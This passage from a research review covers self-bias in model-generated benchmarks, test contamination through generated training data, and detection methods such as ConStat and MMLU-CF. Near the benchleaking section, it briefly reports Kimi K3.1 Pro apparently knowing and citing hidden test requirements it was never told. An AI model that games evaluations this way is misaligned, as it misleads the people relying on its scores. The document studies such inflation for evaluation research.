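Gemini 2.0 Flash's answer keys got slightly worse, from 90.0% correct to 89.1%. Other models' answers can mislead as well as help, because models tend to make the same mistakes. In the Colombian law study, a majority vote of 15 models was correct on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was correct on 90.5%.

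### Tests with no family advantage

Other researchers have found little self-bias. In BenchBench, for example, Zheng and colleagues found only modest advantages for models from the generator's family.

*From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (Yoa, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes ATAD, a test in which models look for flaws in short texts, such as a sentence that contradicts the others. A "teacher" model writes each problem, an "orchestrator" checks it, and a "student" tries to solve it. If the student succeeds, the teacher writes a harder version. The test keeps the version the student fails, or the last valid one if the process reaches its limit. In the main experiment, one model played all three roles for each test.

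The table shows the accuracy of the four generators on all four tests of 700 problems, with each model's score on its own test in bold.

| Tested model | GPT-4o's test | Gemini 2.0 Flash's test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's test | Llama 3.3 70B's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | **72.4%** | 44.7% | 62.7% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.9% | **44.3%** | 61.9% | 57.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.9% | 47.4% | **63.3%** | 56.3% |
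| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.4% | 43.6% | 64.6% | **51.4%** |

No model came first on its own test, and each scored within 1.3 points of the average of the other three. This is better evidence than the paper's summary measure, the Bias Index, which subtracts the average accuracy of all other models from that of the generator's family. Yoa and colleagues report values from −0.57 to +2.00, but applying their formula to their published scores gives +13.9 for the GPT family, −4.8 for Gemini, −9.1 for Claude and +4.3 for Llama. These larger gaps don't show bias either, because they mostly reflect which families include weak models, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, which scored below 25% on every test.

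*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models as agents that use external tools such as databases and web services. Models from several families wrote the 750 tasks. On average, models scored only 0.5 points higher on tasks written by their own family than on the rest, but this gap varied widely.

| Model | Tasks from its own family | Other tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
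| GPT-5.4 mini | 52.2% | 24.0% | +28.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 71.9% | 46.4% | +25.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.1% | 52.0% | −7.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3% | 41.8% | −18.5 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 24.0% | 43.0% | −19.0 |

The published totals imply that the last two models faced only about 25 to 30 tasks from their own families, so chance could explain much of their deficits. GLM-5.1 faced roughly 115, too many for chance to explain a 25-point gap. That gap may still not be self-bias, because GLM's tasks may have been easier for every model.

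*OenoBench* (2026), a test of wine knowledge, shows how simple differences of this kind can mislead. Anthropic's models scored 9 to 10 points higher on questions from their own family than on the others, OpenAI's about the same, and Google's 6 to 10 points lower. Google's questions were harder for every family, so Google's models weren't at a particular disadvantage on them. Anthropic's questions were easier only for Anthropic's models, which is the pattern expected from self-bias. Dividing by the reference models' accuracy, as Yuan and colleagues did, distinguishes self-bias from differences in question difficulty.

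### Why the results differ

Better checking is one likely explanation, since wrong answer keys caused most of the self-bias that Yuan and colleagues found. When Yoa and colleagues generated GPT-4o's test without the orchestrator, GPT-4o scored 68.3% and the other three models scored 65.0% to 65.7%. GPT-4o's lead of about 3 points disappeared with the orchestrator. This fits the explanation that checking removes faulty problems that favor the generator, though a 3-point lead on 700 problems could be partly chance.

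Kamiński and colleagues relied less on a model's opinion. A model first completed each task with real tools, and a program discarded the task if the recorded run didn't meet its requirements. A program also scored the tested models by checking for required effects, such as a database change or a value in a tool's output. When the team audited 100 tasks by hand, 95 were valid as written.

This method may still favour a model that works the same way as the one that wrote the task. The tested models received recorded tool results, so a call that had no counterpart in the original run returned an error. Human reviewers of one model's runs would have passed about half of those that the program failed. GLM-5.1 may have benefited if it tended to make the same calls as related models, but Kamiński and colleagues didn't test this.

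Having a program decide which answers are valid may also prevent judge models from favouring their own text. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a review of the research, describes this preference as real but small and uneven. In one of the studies it cites, eight of 20 judges favoured their own answers and nine marked them down. Another study, in which a program decided validity, found no such preference in four model families, although it could have missed effects smaller than 13 points.

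Fixed templates could reduce self-bias by limiting what a generator can ask about. ATAD, for example, specifies seven kinds of flaw, the format of each problem and the subject areas. But templates can only help to a limited extent, because question domain and style together accounted for only a third of the effects Yuan and colleagues measured in mathematics and a fifth in language understanding.

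In ATAD, the same model acts as teacher and student, so the test tends to keep problems that this model has just failed. This lowers the model's score on its own test and could hide a remaining self-bias. Studies that compare whole model families are also likely to find smaller effects than SILENCER, which tests each model on its own questions, because related models don't share every mistake.

Pooling tasks written by several model families limits how much any remaining bias affects scores. In DynamicMCPBench, no family wrote more than 18% of the full set of tasks. GLM-5.1's large advantage on its own family's tasks therefore raised its overall score only from 46.4% to 50.3%.

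Kamiński and colleagues then recalculated every model's score without the tasks written by its own family. GLM-5.1 fell from second place to third, and the rank correlation with the original ranking was 0.997. Anyone who pools several generators can make the same check without running the models again, if they record which model wrote each item.

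## Can generated training data leak the test?

A test with correct answer keys and questions from several generators still gives inflated scores if the models being tested have already trained on those questions. Generated training data can contain the questions even if nobody copied them, because a generator can write its own version of a question it has seen.

### How test questions get into generated data

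Generated data leaks the test most directly when a developer uses test items as seeds. Suppose a developer who wants a model to do better at economics puts the monopoly item into a Self-Instruct prompt. The model might generate "Which term describes a market where a single firm supplies a large number of customers?" along with the answer, which would put a reworded test item in the training data.

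A generator can do the same without seeds if its pretraining text included the benchmark. Prompted for an economics question, it may produce a partly memorized one from MMLU. Some questions are so common that any generator would eventually write them.

InstructGPT-003 generated CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming instructions with solutions, using the Self-Instruct method. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found reworded counterparts in CodeAlpaca for 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems (12.8%). For example, both sets include the problem of adding up the numbers from 1 to *n*. This is a common beginner's exercise, so the match doesn't show that InstructGPT-003 had seen HumanEval, but training on CodeAlpaca still helps a model on HumanEval.

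Code that people wrote can leak test problems too. Yang and colleagues found counterparts for 31 HumanEval problems in 500,000 examples from The Stack, a collection of public code. But counterparts were about 17 times as common per example in CodeAlpaca, a model-generated dataset 25 times smaller.

Seeding only from a benchmark's training portion is safer but not completely safe. MATH's test portion includes the question "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?", and its training portion includes almost the same question, with "divisible by" instead of "multiples of". Yang and colleagues found 79 such cases among the 5,000 test problems.

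### What n-gram overlap and embedding search miss

Developers usually look for test questions in training data by checking for n-gram overlap. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words, and the check flags any training example that shares a long enough run with a test item. OpenAI looked for 13 words in a row for GPT-3 and 50 characters in a row for GPT-4. The check is fast but only catches copied wording. The monopoly question has 12 words, so a 13-word filter would miss even an exact copy if the answer options were left out. The reworded version above shares only two consecutive words with the original, "a market".

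N-gram overlap can also flag different questions as matches. Two MMLU questions on group theory concern different statements but have the same four options ("True, True", "False, False" and so on), which is enough to flag them.

Embedding search compares meanings instead. It converts each text into a list of numbers, as YourBench does to find near-identical questions, and usually measures how close two lists **a** and **b** are by their cosine similarity:

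similarity = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + …) ÷ (length of **a** × length of **b**)

Developers can look for leaks by turning each question into a list of numbers and computing the cosine similarity between training and test questions. The similarity is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. The developer must choose a threshold for flagging a pair, and Yang and colleagues found that no single threshold suits every subject. Abstract algebra questions resemble one another, so a threshold of 0.4 flags many pairs of different questions. A threshold of 0.8 works for algebra but misses reworded questions in sociology.

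Yang and colleagues proposed using embedding search only to find the closest training examples, then having a strong model such as GPT-4 judge each pair. They compared the methods on three MMLU subjects, using 100 reworded pairs and 100 random pairs. The table gives the range of F1 scores across the subjects. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged pairs that are duplicates) and recall (the share of duplicates flagged) in the same way as ROUGE-L. Random flagging scores 0.5.

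| Method | Exact copies | Reworded in English | Translated into Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of 10 words | 0.82–1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings from an English model | 0.98–1.00 | 0.81–0.99 | 0–0.18 |
| Embeddings from a multilingual model | 0.94–1.00 | 0.11–0.99 | 0.94–1.00 |
| Embedding search plus a judge model | 1.00 | 0.94–0.97 | 0.95–0.99 |

The word-overlap scores are zero partly because the model rewrote a question again whenever an n-gram check still flagged it. Random pairs are also easy to tell apart. A real training set contains many similar questions that aren't duplicates, so the judge model would probably produce more false positives there.

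Self-Instruct's ROUGE-L filter doesn't help either, because it compares new instructions only with the pool, never with a test.

Yang and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 2 on reworded versions of whole tests to find out how much this could raise scores. The 7-billion-parameter model's MMLU score rose from 45.3% to 88.5% when they reworded only the questions, and to 82.0% when they also reworded the options. Its GSM8K score rose from 14.6% to 86.7%. On HumanEval, the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama went from 36.0% to 81.1%, ahead of GPT-4's 67.0%.

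These gains, on models from 2023, are close to the most that rewording could produce. The training data consisted entirely of test questions, and on MMLU the models went through it 16 times, a setup no developer would create by accident.

### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's data

Outsiders can rarely check how much accidental contamination there is, because most companies keep their training data private. The Allen Institute for AI, however, made the training data for its Olmo 3 models public. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text in total. They call training on semantic duplicates soft contamination.

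They used much the same two steps as Yang and colleagues. Embedding search found the training examples closest to each test item, and Gemini 3 Flash judged up to 100 of them from each of five datasets. Gemini 3 Pro then re-examined the pairs Flash had flagged.

They applied this to MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and to competition problems from the website CodeForces. Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have one.

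False alarms can inflate these percentages, because one wrong verdict among a hundred candidates is enough to mark a problem as duplicated. On 190 pairs the team had labelled by hand, the first judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates in some categories. These errors can't explain the MBPP result, since the closest match was a duplicate for about 90% of the problems. The CodeForces figure is less secure, because only 28.4% of those problems had a duplicate as their closest match, and the rest of the 75.9% came from searching further down the list. The judge also missed many real duplicates, including 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which the training problem was a more general version of the test problem. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore regard their figures as lower bounds.

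They also define a semantic duplicate broadly, as any training problem that teaches a model what it needs to solve the test item, even if the two problems look different.

| Relationship between the two problems | CodeForces pairs | MBPP pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Reworded in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| In another programming or human language | 1.9% | 8.9% |
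| Training problem is more general | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Opposite version of the same problem | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

One MBPP problem, for instance, is to find the stretch of a binary string where the zeros most outnumber the ones. Its duplicate is to find the stretch of a list with the largest sum. Both use the same textbook algorithm. If duplicates had to be the same problem in different words, only about 30% of the pairs would count, so the share of contaminated test items would also be lower.

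Standard filters caught very few of these pairs. The best single method, the 50-character match used for GPT-4, caught 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.3% of the MBPP pairs. All the methods together caught 10.9% and 0.6%. The Olmo team had already filtered its data, so some easier cases may have been removed before the search. Still, other developers describe similar methods. Spiesberger and colleagues found that only one of nine model releases, Gemini 2.5, mentioned checking for matches in meaning, and it gave no details.

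Filtering can also miss exact copies. Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data contained at least 49.5% of the test problems from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team reported a score. The team has since corrected the error.

### What semantic duplicates do to scores

Spiesberger and colleagues then measured the effect on Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter instruct model. They split each of three benchmarks (MBPP, ZebraLogic and MuSR) in half, trained the model on duplicates of one half, the seen items, and tested it on both halves. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote worked answers for the training data. MuSR consists of murder mysteries that a program builds from a tree of clues, so the researchers could generate a new story from the same tree.

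| Benchmark | Before training | Semantic duplicates, seen half | Semantic duplicates, unseen half | Exact copies, seen half | Exact copies, unseen half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.5% | 87.9% | 87.9% | 87.3% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 63.0% | 48.8% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | 48.4% | 43.4% |

The MuSR row is for the most heavily altered stories, and the ZebraLogic row is for paraphrased puzzles. Changing the puzzles' subject and clue order as well as their wording lowered the ZebraLogic score to about 28%.

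On MuSR, the model improved as much on the half of the mysteries it hadn't trained on as on the half it had. Recall can't explain the gains on the unseen half, so the model must have learned how to handle this kind of mystery. Whether that should count as contamination depends on whether the skill is useful elsewhere. Spiesberger and colleagues use "shallow generalization" for gains that extend to the rest of the same benchmark but not to related ones.

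Their evidence that the gains stop there is weak, as they acknowledge. For MuSR, the related benchmark was TrueDetective, another set of mysteries, and Olmo 3's score on it stayed around 28%. Random guessing scores about 24%, so the test may be too hard to show an improvement. For ZebraLogic, they used ARC-Challenge, which has school science questions instead of logic puzzles. The most suitable comparison was HumanEval for MBPP, and there the skill did transfer, with the score rising from 55.3% to 67.0% after training on semantic duplicates.

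They also trained the model on the non-duplicate examples closest to each benchmark, which produced no real gain. For MuSR, however, even the closest examples had a similarity of only about 0.4, and none was a similar mystery, so this comparison can't show whether training on new mysteries of the same type would have worked just as well.

In a further experiment, they used a more realistic number of duplicates. About 40% of the MBPP matches they sampled from the most similar 0.1% of the data were semantic duplicates, which implies about four duplicates of each test item per 10,000 training examples. They fine-tuned three pretrained models on 10,000 ordinary examples, then repeated the training with 500 of them replaced by four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR mysteries. The table gives accuracy on the other 125 mysteries after ten passes through the data.

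| Model | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Semantic duplicates added 10 to 11 points on mysteries that had no duplicate in the training data. On mysteries with duplicates, both Qwen models scored 99% or more after training on exact copies, and between 73% and 78% after training on semantic duplicates. Exact copies are evidently much better for memorizing an answer, but semantic duplicates help at least as much as exact copies on the rest of the benchmark.

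The two versions of Olmo scored about the same after five passes. Part of Olmo's gain came from the version without duplicates getting worse between the fifth and tenth passes. The "natural" rate comes from MBPP, whose simple exercises are widespread. The researchers found no MuSR duplicates in Olmo's data, so the natural rate for MuSR was close to zero.

### What an n-gram audit can establish

Developers now rewrite web pages to produce more pretraining text, which could create semantic duplicates on a far larger scale. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) used a 1.7-billion-parameter model to turn web pages into tutorials, tables, math problems and FAQs. The resulting dataset, FinePhrase, has 486 billion tokens, and small models trained partly on it did better on benchmarks than models trained on web text alone.

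To rule out contamination as the reason, Niklaus and colleagues ran an n-gram audit, which flagged 735 documents per billion tokens in the rewritten text and 841 in the web pages it came from. This is good evidence that the generator didn't add many exact copies of test questions from memory, but it is weak evidence about paraphrases. If a web page contains a test question, the rewritten page may contain the same question in new words, which the audit can miss. The lower count could therefore mean that rewriting removed test questions or only reworded them.

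At that rate, the whole dataset would contain roughly 357,000 flagged documents out of 1.35 billion, although some of them will share only a common phrase with a test.

The date of a test can be more informative than an audit. In *CHIMERA*, Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 list 1,179 topics in eight subjects and write problems on them, without any benchmark items as seeds. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the 9,225 problems that passed their checks. Its score on GPQA Diamond rose from 65.8% to 70.1%. GPT-5 could have seen that test and reworded some of its questions, which an n-gram overlap check would be unlikely to reveal. But the largest gain, from 57.3% to 67.0%, was on the HMMT mathematics competition of November 2025, and GPT-5 can't have remembered those questions because the version that wrote the problems dates from August 2025.

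### Benchmaxxing and benchleaking

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, November 2026) distinguishes two ways of raising a benchmark score. Benchmaxxing means optimising a model toward a benchmark without training on its test items, for example by generating similar questions or tuning the model to the answer format. Benchleaking means that the test items themselves enter the training data. Reworded test questions fall between the two, since they aren't copies but can have the same answers.

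Qin and colleagues looked for benchleaking in pretrained models by letting them write past their answers. They gave the model an ordinary few-shot prompt with one test question, let it continue after its answer with further questions until it reached a length limit, and checked whether those questions came from the same test. A question counted as leaked only if it hadn't appeared in the prompt and the model wrote all of it, including its options or passage and the correct answer. They ignored differences in capitalization and spacing but did not count paraphrases.

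Yang and colleagues had described an older method, which gives a model the first part of a test question to complete. The model might guess the rest, so a match isn't proof of a leak. Guessing can't explain several complete questions in the right order, which Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base produced. After answering an MMLU question on abstract algebra, it wrote out the next three in the test, with options and answers. After one HumanEval problem, it reproduced the next four with their official solutions, including the misspelling "examble".

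The table shows the share of each test that leaked from four models, and the models' average scores on 20 benchmarks before and after Qin and colleagues marked every leaked item wrong. OpenBookQA is a set of elementary science questions.

| Pretrained model | HumanEval | OpenBookQA | GSM8K | MMLU | Average score | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 9.1% | 0% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
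| Hy3-preview-Base (Tencent) | 6.7% | 0% | 5.1% | under 0.1% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 0% | 4.4% | 0.5% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base (Baidu) | 96.3% | 85.4% | 80.1% | 6.9% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

ERNIE goes from first place to last. The adjusted average exaggerates the effect of the leak, however, because it is calculated as if ERNIE would have failed every leaked question without having seen it. A fairer comparison uses the published figures for GPQA's main set of 448 questions, where ERNIE scored 59.2% and 34.6% of the questions leaked. ERNIE therefore answered about 76% of the leaked questions correctly and 50% of the others. The other three models scored between 47.5% and 50.9% on the full set, so ERNIE's lead came entirely from the leaked questions. On GSM8K, the same calculation gives about 92% on leaked questions and 87% on the rest.

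Those estimates could be too low if ERNIE had also seen questions that it didn't recite. Zero matches don't prove that a model's training data contained no test questions, and the strict matching rule misses many leaked questions. For example, HumanEval+ has the same problems as HumanEval but partly different official solutions. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ problem descriptions, but only 6.1% of the problems counted as leaked because the solutions had to match too.

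The rule can also overcount leaks. WinoGrande, a test of common sense, consists of pairs of sentences that differ by one word, so a model that sees one sentence can easily write the other. The rule counted 12.6% to 14.4% of the test as leaked for each of the four models. Qin and colleagues say this isn't evidence of contamination, but they still mark those items wrong in the adjusted averages. Marking them wrong accounts for about a third of the small drops in the average scores of DeepSeek's and Tencent's models.

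The test doesn't show how the questions got into the training data. If a model recites them in their original order, that suggests it trained on the benchmark file or a copy, which a crawler could have collected or a developer could have added. Generated data is a less likely source, because a generator would seldom reproduce a whole benchmark in order.

Qin and colleagues also found signs of benchleaking in Kimi K3.1 Pro, an agent that had received further training after pretraining. One task was to harmonise a melody in the style of a Bach chorale. Its hidden tests checked the range of each of the four voices, which the task description didn't mention. When prompted to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave all four ranges. While solving 63 tasks normally, it mentioned a hidden requirement in nine of them, compared with one for the earlier Kimi K3. A judge model counted these mentions,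 so the exact numbers are uncertain. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score also fell on modified versions of familiar coding tasks, which is more typical of benchmaxxing.

### How much exposure raises a score

Finding a test question in the training data doesn't show how much it helped. *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) measured this by pretraining models from scratch on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test. Models trained with up to ten copies did about as badly as those trained with none, but models trained with around 100 copies scored close to the maximum.

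The MATH test has about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies is a very large amount, equal to about 2% of the largest model's training data and about a fifth of the smallest's. The models were tiny, with at most 344 million parameters, and the larger ones gained more from contamination. A much larger model might memorize the test from fewer copies.

The models had only memorized the solutions. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell to between 0% and 0.04%, the same as without contamination. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choice of each token more random, cut the score of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, because one wrong token could make the whole solution wrong. Further training on new text also weakened the effect of contamination.

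In *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026), by contrast, the benefit remained after rewording. Singh created 2,048 programming tasks, each of which depended on a private fact that no model could work out, such as which of four values was paired with a particular made-up code. Two copies of the same model each trained on the facts for a different half of the tasks. For every task, one copy had seen the fact and the other hadn't, so differences in difficulty between tasks couldn't affect the comparison.

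Singh did this with Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B on database queries and Python programs. Without the fact, the models scored about 25%, the same as guessing. Exposure raised this by 3.2 to 10.7 points. The gain was almost the same after rewording (3.2 to 10.3 points) and smaller but still clear when the names of the data fields changed (2.8 to 5.6 points).

The two studies differ because the models had to remember different things. In LeakScale, the made-up code stayed the same in every version of a task, so a model only had to connect it with one short value. Schaeffer and colleagues' models had to recite a long solution, and could do so only when the problem had its original wording. Questions that require a single fact, like many in MMLU, are closer to the LeakScale tasks.

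Neither study shows how much ordinary contamination inflates a particular benchmark score. Singh's training repeated each record 32 times, and even then the best model got only 35.7% of the tasks right. The facts were also arbitrary, whereas a capable model can work out the answers to many real test questions without having seen them, so exposure has less room to raise its score.

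## Can regenerated tests avoid or expose contamination?

Searches of training data rarely find reworded test questions, and outsiders usually can't search the data. But anyone who can run a model can give it a new test that closely resembles the old one. If the model does much worse on the new questions, training on the old ones may have inflated its original score.

### What a gap between two scores can mean

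Suppose a model scores 85% on an old economics test and 70% on a new one covering the same topics. It may have trained on the old questions, but the 15-point gap has other possible causes:

- The new questions may be harder.
- Some of the new answer keys may be wrong.
- The format may have changed, for example from four options to ten.
- The developer may have tuned the model to the old test's style without training on its items.
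- If either test is short, part of the gap may be chance.

Giving both tests to other models helps separate these causes. If ten other models also lose about 15 points, the new test is probably just harder. If they lose only 3, difficulty can't explain most of the first model's loss. The comparison can also reveal an inflated score when a model does equally well on both tests, because the new test may be easier.

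People can also write the new test. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, built GSM1k to match GSM8K by closely following the process used to create it. Accuracy was up to eight points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, according to Bommarito. Because people wrote the questions, there was no generator that could recite GSM8K from memory or favour its own family of models, but human authorship doesn't guarantee equal difficulty. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) note in *ConStat* that slight differences between the two sets may explain part of the drop, and that the GSM1k study had no statistical test to determine whether they do.

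### How ConStat corrects for difficulty

ConStat tests whether a model's benchmark score is too high compared with its results on similar questions. Dekoninck and colleagues call any such excess "contamination", whatever the cause. "Inflation" is a clearer word, because their definition excludes a model that saw a few test items and gained nothing from them, but can include a model whose developer tried hundreds of versions and kept the one with the best benchmark score.

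The method has four steps:

1. GPT-4-Turbo sees a few items from the benchmark and writes new ones like them, much as in Self-Instruct. The examples change from prompt to prompt to add variety. Dekoninck and colleagues generated about 1,000 questions for each benchmark.
2. Twenty reference models from established developers take both tests. The researchers add an imaginary model that guesses at random.
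3. A program sorts the old scores and the new scores separately, pairs them by rank, and fits a smooth curve through the pairs. The curve converts any score on the new test into the score to expect on the old one.
4. The program subtracts the expected score from the model's actual score on the old test.

estimated inflation = old score − old score expected from the new score

Here is an invented example with five reference models:

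| | Lowest | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New test | 25% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| Old test | 25% | 45% | 58% | 70% | 85% |

The two scores in a column may belong to different models, because only the ranks matter. Suppose another model scores 50% on the new test and 71% on the old one. A score of 50% on the new test corresponds to 58% on the old one, so the estimated inflation is 13 points. The other 8 points of the 21-point gap come from the new test being harder.

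To see whether 13 points could be chance, the program redraws the questions and the reference models at random many times and recalculates the inflation each time. It then computes a lower bound:

lower bound = 2 × average inflation − 95th percentile of the inflation estimates

If the average is 13 and the 95th percentile is 20, the lower bound is 6, so the model's old score is very probably inflated by at least 6 points.

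Dekoninck and colleagues used two other kinds of reference test. One contains the benchmark's own questions, reworded by GPT-4-Turbo, and a gap there suggests that the model memorized particular wordings. The other is a different benchmark for the same skill, such as MathQA for GSM8K. A gap there is the weakest evidence, because two benchmarks can differ in many ways unrelated to contamination.

### What ConStat found

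The researchers first tested ConStat on models that they had contaminated on purpose. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, on half of a benchmark, using either the original questions or reworded ones. With newly generated reference questions, ConStat flagged 60 of the 61 models. Rival methods look for signs that a model has memorized particular items. The best of them flagged 43 models, even though the researchers had tuned it with information that outsiders wouldn't have. The only rival that needed no such tuning flagged ten.

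ConStat's estimates also closely followed the real inflation, which the researchers measured as a model's score on the half it had seen minus its score on the half it hadn't (*r*² = 0.94). But all 61 models had trained on test items, so the experiment doesn't show how often the method flags a clean model. Its significance threshold should keep that rate to about 5%.

Reworded questions were a weaker check for contamination than new ones. Among the GSM8K models that ConStat flagged as contaminated using reworded questions, the estimated score inflation was on average 2.28 times larger when measured against new questions. The models could evidently still answer many paraphrases of questions they had trained on, so a paraphrased test would have missed more than half of the inflation.

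Dekoninck and colleagues then tested each of the 20 reference models against the other 19. The table lists every case in which generated questions gave a significant result after correction for the number of tests.

| Model | Benchmark | Score | Estimated inflation (points) | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | GSM8K | 39.0% | 8.3 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | ARC-Challenge | 69.0% | 7.6 | 4.6 |
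| Llama 2 70B Instruct | HellaSwag | 85.6% | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | HellaSwag | 83.7% | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | HellaSwag | 86.5% | 3.1 | 1.2 |

Outside the reference group, Yi-34B's scores were inflated by about 6 points on both ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. The three top-ranked 7-billion-parameter models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, had GSM8K scores inflated by about 7 points. These models may never have trained on the test questions, though. Many developers there merged existing models and kept the mixture with the best benchmark scores, and choosing the best of thousands of entries also inflates scores.

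In the comparison between different benchmarks, Phi-2 scored 39 points higher on GSM8K than expected from its MathQA result. This gap is much larger, but it probably isn't inflation. GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning, while MathQA requires it to give the letter of an option immediately. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that MathQA's format gave Phi-2, which was trained to reason, no chance to do so.

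ConStat detects inflation only relative to the reference models. If all of them had gained five points from training on a benchmark, the gain would appear in the curve as a difference in difficulty. Contaminated reference models therefore tend to hide inflation in other models rather than cause false alarms. ConStat flagged none of the 20 models on MMLU, which could mean that their scores were sound or that all were inflated by about the same amount.

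GPT-4-Turbo is also likely to do well on questions it wrote, so Dekoninck and colleagues consider the method unreliable for testing that model. They expect wrong answer keys to lower all models' scores equally and so cancel out, which is too optimistic because related models often make the same mistakes. A model that shares GPT-4-Turbo's errors would score too high on the new test, making its old score look less inflated than it is.

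### MMLU-CF

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) built *MMLU-CF*, a "contamination-free" replacement for MMLU. They collected 2.7 million multiple-choice questions with answers from more than 200 billion web documents, on over 3,000 website domains, rather than having a model write new questions. Removing duplicates, badly formatted questions and non-English questions left about 1.66 million.

GPT-4o then rated the questions' difficulty from 0 to 9, using MMLU questions as examples. The team sampled 50,000 questions with ratings centred on 6. Nearly a third of MMLU's questions rate below 4, so the new test was designed to be harder than MMLU. GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude scored the sampled questions for quality and safety, and the team chose the final 20,000 from those averaging more than 4 out of 5.

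Three rules then changed each question:

- GPT-4o rewords the question.
- The options change places, except that "None of the above" or "All of the above" stays last.
- With a probability of one half, "None of the other choices" replaces one option at random. If it replaces the correct option, it becomes the correct answer.

Applying the rules to the monopoly item could produce "Which term describes a market with a single seller and many buyers?" with the options perfect competition, none of the other choices, monopsony and oligopoly. A model that had memorized "monopoly" could not select it, because it is no longer an option. The third rule can also spoil a question. If the original had included "natural monopoly" as a wrong option, replacing "monopoly" would leave "natural monopoly" as a better answer than the new key.

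The team kept 10,000 of the questions private as a test set and published the other 10,000 as a validation set. Outsiders can submit a model, and the team runs it on the private questions. The two halves have a similar mix of subjects and difficulty, so a model trained on the public half should score higher on it than on the private half. Comparing the two scores requires no reference models. The gaps were small for every model when Zhao and colleagues published the test.

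One drawback of a private test is that outsiders cannot check its answer keys, although faults in the public half are a good guide to the quality of the private keys. Another is that testing a model through its developer's servers sends the developer the questions, though not the answer key.

### How much of the drop is contamination?

Zhao and colleagues listed scores for 50 models with five solved examples in the prompt. The table shows some of them.

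| Model | MMLU | MMLU-CF | Drop (points) | Rank on MMLU | Rank on MMLU-CF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 92.3% | 80.3% | 12.0 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.8% | 76.3% | 14.5 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 73.4% | 14.6 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.3% | 68.8% | 17.5 | 7 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85.3% | 71.6% | 13.7 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen2 72B | 82.3% | 63.7% | 18.6 | 13 | 20 |
| Llama 3 70B | 82.0% | 68.9% | 13.1 | 14 | 10 |
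| Gemma 2 27B | 75.2% | 63.9% | 11.3 | 25 | 19 |

Every model lost points, and the five best kept their order. Zhao and colleagues attribute the large drops in rank partly to contamination, but their own experiments suggest that most of the lost points have other causes. GPT-4o lost 14.6 points in all. Before any rewriting, it scored 79.8% on the web questions, 8.2 points below its MMLU score. Some of that gap could be inflation on MMLU, but the team had also chosen harder questions. The "None of the other choices" rule lowered the score by another 4.5 points, and the team acknowledges that this rule makes questions harder. Rewording and shuffling together lowered it by only 1.9.

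The team also applied the same rules to MMLU for a fairer comparison. Rewording and shuffling shouldn't make a question harder, so if scores fell more on MMLU than on the web questions, that would suggest that models remembered MMLU's wording.

| Points lost after rewording and shuffling | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.0 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| Web questions | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
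| Difference | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.9 |

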